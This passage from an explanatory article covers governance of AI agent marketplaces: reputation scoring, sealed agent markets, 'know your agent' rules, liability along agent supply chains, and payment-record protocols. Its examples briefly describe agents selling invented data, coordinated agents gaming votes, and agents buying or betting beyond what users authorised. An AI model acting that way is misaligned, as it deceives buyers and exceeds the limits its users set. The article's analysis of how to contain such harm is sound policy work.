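Someone must also decide how hard each tier is to reach. Baxi describes how each option for making that decision could fail, but leaves the question open. Powerful companies could influence a central authority to keep out competitors. If participants voted, coordinated agents could vote to lower the standard. If a formula set the thresholds from the scores of existing agents, operators would start trying to manipulate the distribution of scores.

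### A score that buyers and sellers can't write

In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), the reputation score comes from the system that checks the work. Agents vote on how to divide up jobs, software carries out the agreed contracts, and people judge disputes. Agents may set budgets, deadlines and quality standards, but only people may change the rules for calculating reputation, the size of stakes or how much reputation counts in bidding.

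Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5, and each job moves it towards the latest verified result. When agents bid for work, the formula is

0.6 × reputation × fit with the task + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget)

Suppose the budget for the battery report is $6, and both bidders fit the task perfectly. If B has a reputation of 0.9 and asks for $5, a newcomer has to bid $1.40 to match it. Reputation also affects pay. Before fees, a seller receives from 75% of its price with a score of zero to 125% with a perfect score, and the bonus comes from a shared treasury. At the default settings, that treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so the people in charge would have to adjust the fees or payments.

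Software can confirm an exact calculation, and several agents can repeat a valuable task so the system can compare their results. A person reviews contested work. Research reports would probably often need human review.

Each agent inherits a responsible owner from whoever created it, and a panel of at least five people can penalize that owner by taking their stake or freezing the agent. An owner willing to lose the stake can still misbehave until someone notices.

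Ruan and Zhang planned 40 main runs, which the paper reports as still in progress. Each has 200 agents over 200 rounds, including a shock in which 15 hostile agents enter. The pilot runs used five agents and checked only that the experiment was feasible. A fixed decision rule replaces the judges, so even the finished runs won't show how a human panel would behave.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a related design in which rating agencies do the scoring and a separate body audits the agencies for inflated scores. Both designs would make it harder to buy a reputation with fake customers. They would also concentrate power in whoever runs the checks, and a mistaken check would affect a seller's bids, pay and permissions all at once.

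### Markets kept apart from the human economy

A regulator or platform could also limit how far trouble in an agent market spreads. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes such markets by their origin and permeability. People may design a market deliberately, or it may emerge as companies adopt agents. Permeability is how much events inside the market affect the wider economy, and vice versa.

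The argument for separating agent markets from the rest of the economy is that AI agents can trade faster than people can intervene. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents traded in their own currency, and people supervised its exchange for dollars, a crash among agents might do less damage elsewhere. High-risk sectors could also require agents to prove themselves in a sealed market first.

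A market fully sealed off from the wider economy would be useless, because agents need to buy from ordinary businesses and deliver something to people. One company can isolate its own agents, but it can't stop everyone else's from trading in the wider economy, so Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, highly permeable market to form by accident unless governments and companies coordinate.

Today's agent payments fit that expectation, since x402 buyers mostly pay in digital dollars. A separate currency would also do little to protect the user in the battery example, because B's report would carry C's false prices out of the agent market and she would lose money when she acted on them.

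### Open entry or verified owners

Permissionless markets, such as those built on ERC-8004, let any agent register and trade without anyone's approval. A new seller can offer a cent's worth of data within minutes, from any country, without a bank account or a contract with a platform. No gatekeeper can exclude it, favour established sellers or keep a file on everyone it deals with. Buyers rely on the public record and on any stake the seller has deposited.

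"Know your agent" rules would instead require sellers to prove who stands behind them, much as banks must identify their customers. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) make the legal case for requiring an identifiable person at the base of every chain, a verifiable organisation where there is one, a record of the agreed terms, and proof of what the agent may do. They argue that a good reputation shows how an actor has behaved but not who it is. If bad data comes from an unidentified crypto wallet, the buyer has nobody to sue and no court to go to.

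Payment companies make a similar case. Mastercard argues that retailers need to know an agent has authority to buy, and that card issuers need to distinguish its purchases from fraud. These advocates have a financial interest in the issue. Fisher runs Integra Ledger, which sells technology in this field, and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes for a fee.

Verification makes identity resets harder, but it takes honest sellers time and may exclude those without recognised documents. It also affects privacy. Fisher and McCormack acknowledge that the strongest identity systems belong to banks and other intermediaries, not to the people they identify. The blind-signature pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed could hide a seller's name from the marketplace, but a buyer with a claim would then need some way to uncover it.

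Fisher and McCormack would match the checks to the stakes, with far lighter requirements for a two-dollar request than for a five-million-euro contract. This works for a single sale, but in a chain, the price of a purchase may not reflect the damage it can do. C's forty queries cost 40 cents in total and would qualify for the lightest check, yet a user might risk her savings on a report that depends on them.

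### One loss along the chain

Suppose C, at depth 2, sells invented battery prices to B. B bases its $6 report on them, and the user loses $5,000 on an order she places because of the report.

Fisher and McCormack point out that an AI agent has no independent legal existence, so any contract binds the people or companies behind it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms, but leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law. The user can therefore have a valid contract with B's operator, and B's operator can have one with C's, even though nobody read either contract.

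The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that covers who an action belongs to when an automated system carries it out. The parties may agree on a method for deciding this. If they haven't, the action belongs to whoever used the system for that purpose. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and it does not settle who pays when goods are not what the seller claimed.

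Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. The user would claim from B's operator, who couldn't avoid liability by blaming a supplier. B's operator would then claim from C's. The table shows how this works in the example.

| Claim | Basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User against B's operator | The sale of the report | The terms may not cover losses beyond the $6 price |
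| B's operator against C's operator | The sale of the data | C's operator may be unidentifiable, or may owe only 40 cents |
| User against C's operator | No contract between them | She would need another legal ground, such as fraud |
| User against the company that provides A | Its terms of service | A may have followed her instructions correctly |

If C's operator has vanished, B's operator can't pass the loss on, and if B's operator has vanished too, the user bears it. Owner verification helps most in these cases, although knowing who runs C doesn't make a lawsuit over 40 cents worthwhile. The claim becomes worth pursuing only if B's operator has first had to compensate the user.

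A deposit from the seller might cover part of the loss. Tomašev and colleagues would treat a job as successful unless the buyer challenged it within a set period and put up a deposit equal to the seller's. If the buyer did so, a panel would decide who loses the money. If the user discovered the false prices months later, after that period had ended, B would keep the payment and the deposit and lose only reputation.

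Card payments offer some protection against unauthorised purchases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that a bank usually refunds the cardholder first, and can then pass the loss to the merchant if the merchant can't show that the cardholder approved the purchase. The user's problem is different because she did authorise A to buy a report, so proof of authorisation would help B's operator, not her.

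Errors can cause similar losses even when no seller is dishonest. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that is told to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars and loses the money on a bet that nobody authorised. In the article, a group of researchers argues that nobody currently has to repay such a loss. This claim is broad, because the user may have rights under a contract, but she would first have to establish what the contract was.

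### What the records would prove

Fisher and McCormack argue that agents often reduce an agreement to a payment, without recording what quality the seller promised, which country's law applies or what happens if the work is bad. If each agent keeps its own version of the agreement, the versions may conflict, and neither is obviously correct.

In the battery example, the blockchain could show that A paid B and B paid C, but not what C delivered. Without a copy of the data signed by C, B's operator couldn't prove that the false prices came from C. A bad rating for C would add little, because so few ratings are tied to a purchase.

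According to its documentation, one main aim of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. A user signs a mandate that sets out what an agent may spend, and the protocol keeps proof of it. According to Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), AP2 can show the limits a user approved and the information each participant saw. But it doesn't determine who bears the loss or specify how long companies must keep the evidence.

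Stuff's article gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one for under $30. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The article suggests attaching one reference number to the whole task and having the retailer check the user's limits at checkout. Such a number could also let companies track people across services, so it should expire quickly and be visible only to those involved.

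A shared reference would help trace C's data to the report if B used it when paying C, but it wouldn't show that the prices were false. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 cannot check the quality of work, hold payment until delivery or take money back afterwards. A complete AP2 record of the battery purchase might show only that everyone had permission to buy and sell the data.

### Making one agent answer for the rest

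For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At an agreed point, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A firebreak at B would let the user recover losses from B's operator even if no one could find C. Unlike a depth limit, it would not limit how many agents B could hire.

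If one report in a hundred caused a $5,000 loss, B would need to charge an extra $50 per report to cover the losses, which makes no sense for a $6 purchase. B would probably cap its liability, buy insurance or turn down users who planned to rely heavily on the result. If only expensive reports came with a guarantee, people with less money would bear more of the risk. Tomašev and colleagues want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, but they don't say who would pay for it.

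Stopping to ask the user is cheaper but can unfairly shift the blame onto her. She may have no way to judge whether C is a good supplier, and people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without looking closely. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person has little real control and is there mainly to absorb liability.

### Pending legislation and the two controls

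On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in the US Senate. It is a bill and not yet law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts:

- Users could authorise agents to act for them on large online platforms.
- Those platforms would have to let registered agents work with their systems.
- Agents would owe users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that a contract couldn't remove.
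- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would run a register of agent providers.

An earlier draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. CyberScoop reports that the FTC would certify independent bodies to vet the companies that supply agents. This is a form of "know your agent" rule. It mainly concerns agents like A, which act for a user on a large platform, and would do much less about C, a data seller the user never chose.

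The bill would generally require these agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify ways to verify an agent's authority. As Stuff's article points out, the bill doesn't expressly require a single trail of evidence across all the companies in a transaction. NIST's February 2026 draft plan starts with agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later, and B and C are both outsiders to the user.

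Neither the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act nor the UN model law requires a trust score or a call-depth limit, and neither control is among the four main parts of Warner's bill. The parties can still agree to either control. A's contract with B could forbid subcontracting or make B responsible for its suppliers' work. If it forbade subcontracting and B secretly hired C through a separate task, the user would have a claim for breach once the purchase was discovered.
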